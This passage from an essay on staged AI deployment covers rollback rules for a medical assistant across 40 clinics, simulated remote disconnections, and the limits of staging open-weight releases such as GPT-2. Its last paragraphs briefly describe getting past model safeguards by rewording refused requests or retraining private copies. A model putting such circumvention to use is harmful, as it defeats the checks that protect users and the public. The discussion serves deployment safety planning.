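- **All the clinics get worse.** In four weeks they check 1,600 cases between them, many more than the 250 needed to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. If 200 answers are wrong, every clinic returns to supervised use.
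- **The assistant misses emergencies.** Three among 1,600 checked cases send every clinic back. An assistant that misses one in 5,000 would cause this by chance about once in 18 years.
- **A clinic stops reporting.** The developer renews permission only if the clinic has sent its number of checks and errors within the last four weeks. A text message is enough.

At full scale, a single missed emergency would be a poor reason to return to an earlier stage. With 4,000 patients a week, an assistant at the permitted limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 patients would miss about four a week, most of them outside the checked sample. A doctor should investigate each one that comes to light, but sending all 40 clinics back each time would prevent the wider release. The developer might also decide that four a week is too many and that the limit is too lenient.

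The last condition prevents a clinic from continuing indefinitely just because nobody has heard bad news from it. It also lets the developer scale back the deployment without contacting the clinic, by not renewing the permission. This can take up to two weeks, during which a clinic would see about 200 more patients, so somebody on site also needs the authority to switch the assistant off.

The plan takes a lot of doctors' time. If each check takes a doctor ten minutes, the 400 weekly checks in the wider release would take 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time doctors. Cutting the checks to two a week at each clinic would save four-fifths of this time, but each clinic would then need 20 weeks instead of four to check 40 cases.

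### Do early stages resemble distant ones?

The main objection to staged deployment is that the early stages take place where help is near. Engineers visit, the connection works, and the staff have often volunteered. The developer may therefore collect thousands of problem-free cases without learning much about a clinic it can't reach.

Penda's experience supports the objection, even though its clinics were all connected. Testing before deployment had not revealed that the program slowed down when many officers used it at once. Penda's team discovered this by watching staff at every clinic, and engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds. In a clinic that nobody visited, officers might have stopped waiting for the alerts, and the records would have shown only that the officers ignored them.

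A developer can recreate some of the conditions of remote deployment during a limited release. In the 40-clinic plan, engineers would disconnect each of the ten clinics in that release for two weeks. The assistant would run offline for the first week, until its permission expired, and the clinic would use the fallback for the second. The engineers would not answer questions during that time unless a patient was in danger. The test would show whether health workers can recover from a crash, whether the fallback works, and whether the records survive until the connection returns. Including a remote clinic from the silent trial onwards would reveal problems such as local diseases, dim rooms or unreliable electricity before the developer committed to the other 36 remote clinics.

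One remote clinic can't represent all the others. If four of the 40 have an unusual problem, such as a disease that occurs in only one valley, a randomly chosen clinic has a 90% chance of not having it. Even a random sample of ten clinics would miss all four about 30% of the time. The developer should therefore choose clinics that differ as much as possible, although it can only select for differences it knows about.

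A planned disconnection is also milder than a real one. Staff know that it will end and that an engineer can come, and they aren't dealing with a flood and a cholera outbreak at the same time. Some problems appear only at scale. Waymo's checks at dark traffic lights had worked in smaller outages before the blackout overwhelmed them. Other problems take time to appear, so a two-week test can't show the effects of three years without an update. The developer can test a deliberately outdated version of the model, but this can't cover changes that haven't happened yet.

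Staging can therefore reduce surprises at distant sites but not eliminate them. The remaining uncertainty is a reason to give the most distant sites narrower permissions than the trial sites had, at least until there is evidence of how the system performs there. A clinic two days' travel from the nearest doctor might start by using the assistant only to look for danger signs. This would give the least help to the clinics that need it most, so the developer has to weigh the harm from a wrong answer against the harm from having no adviser.

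### Releases with no way back

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't return the model to an earlier stage of deployment, because it can't recall the copies. Publishing the weights also removes all three limits at once, since the developer no longer decides who uses the model, where they use it or what they connect it to.

OpenAI tried to stage such a release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version of 1.5 billion parameters in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. If they had found serious misuse in June, OpenAI could have withheld the two largest versions, but it couldn't have recalled the two already published. The staged release also didn't stop two other researchers from publishing their own replica of the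 full model in August.

A developer can still collect evidence before publishing a model by offering it as a hosted service, watching how people use it, and paying testers to retrain it as an attacker would. The retraining tests matter more, because developers learn little from hosted use about copies from which users have removed the safeguards.

The rule of three doesn't help much with attackers, because it assumes that future cases resemble a random sample of past ones, and attackers choose their cases. A model might refuse 3,000 typical harmful requests and comply with a reworded one. Someone with a private copy can keep rewording requests or retraining the model for as long as they like. If the developer hosts the model, it can block a successful method when it learns of it, but after publishing the weights it can only warn people.
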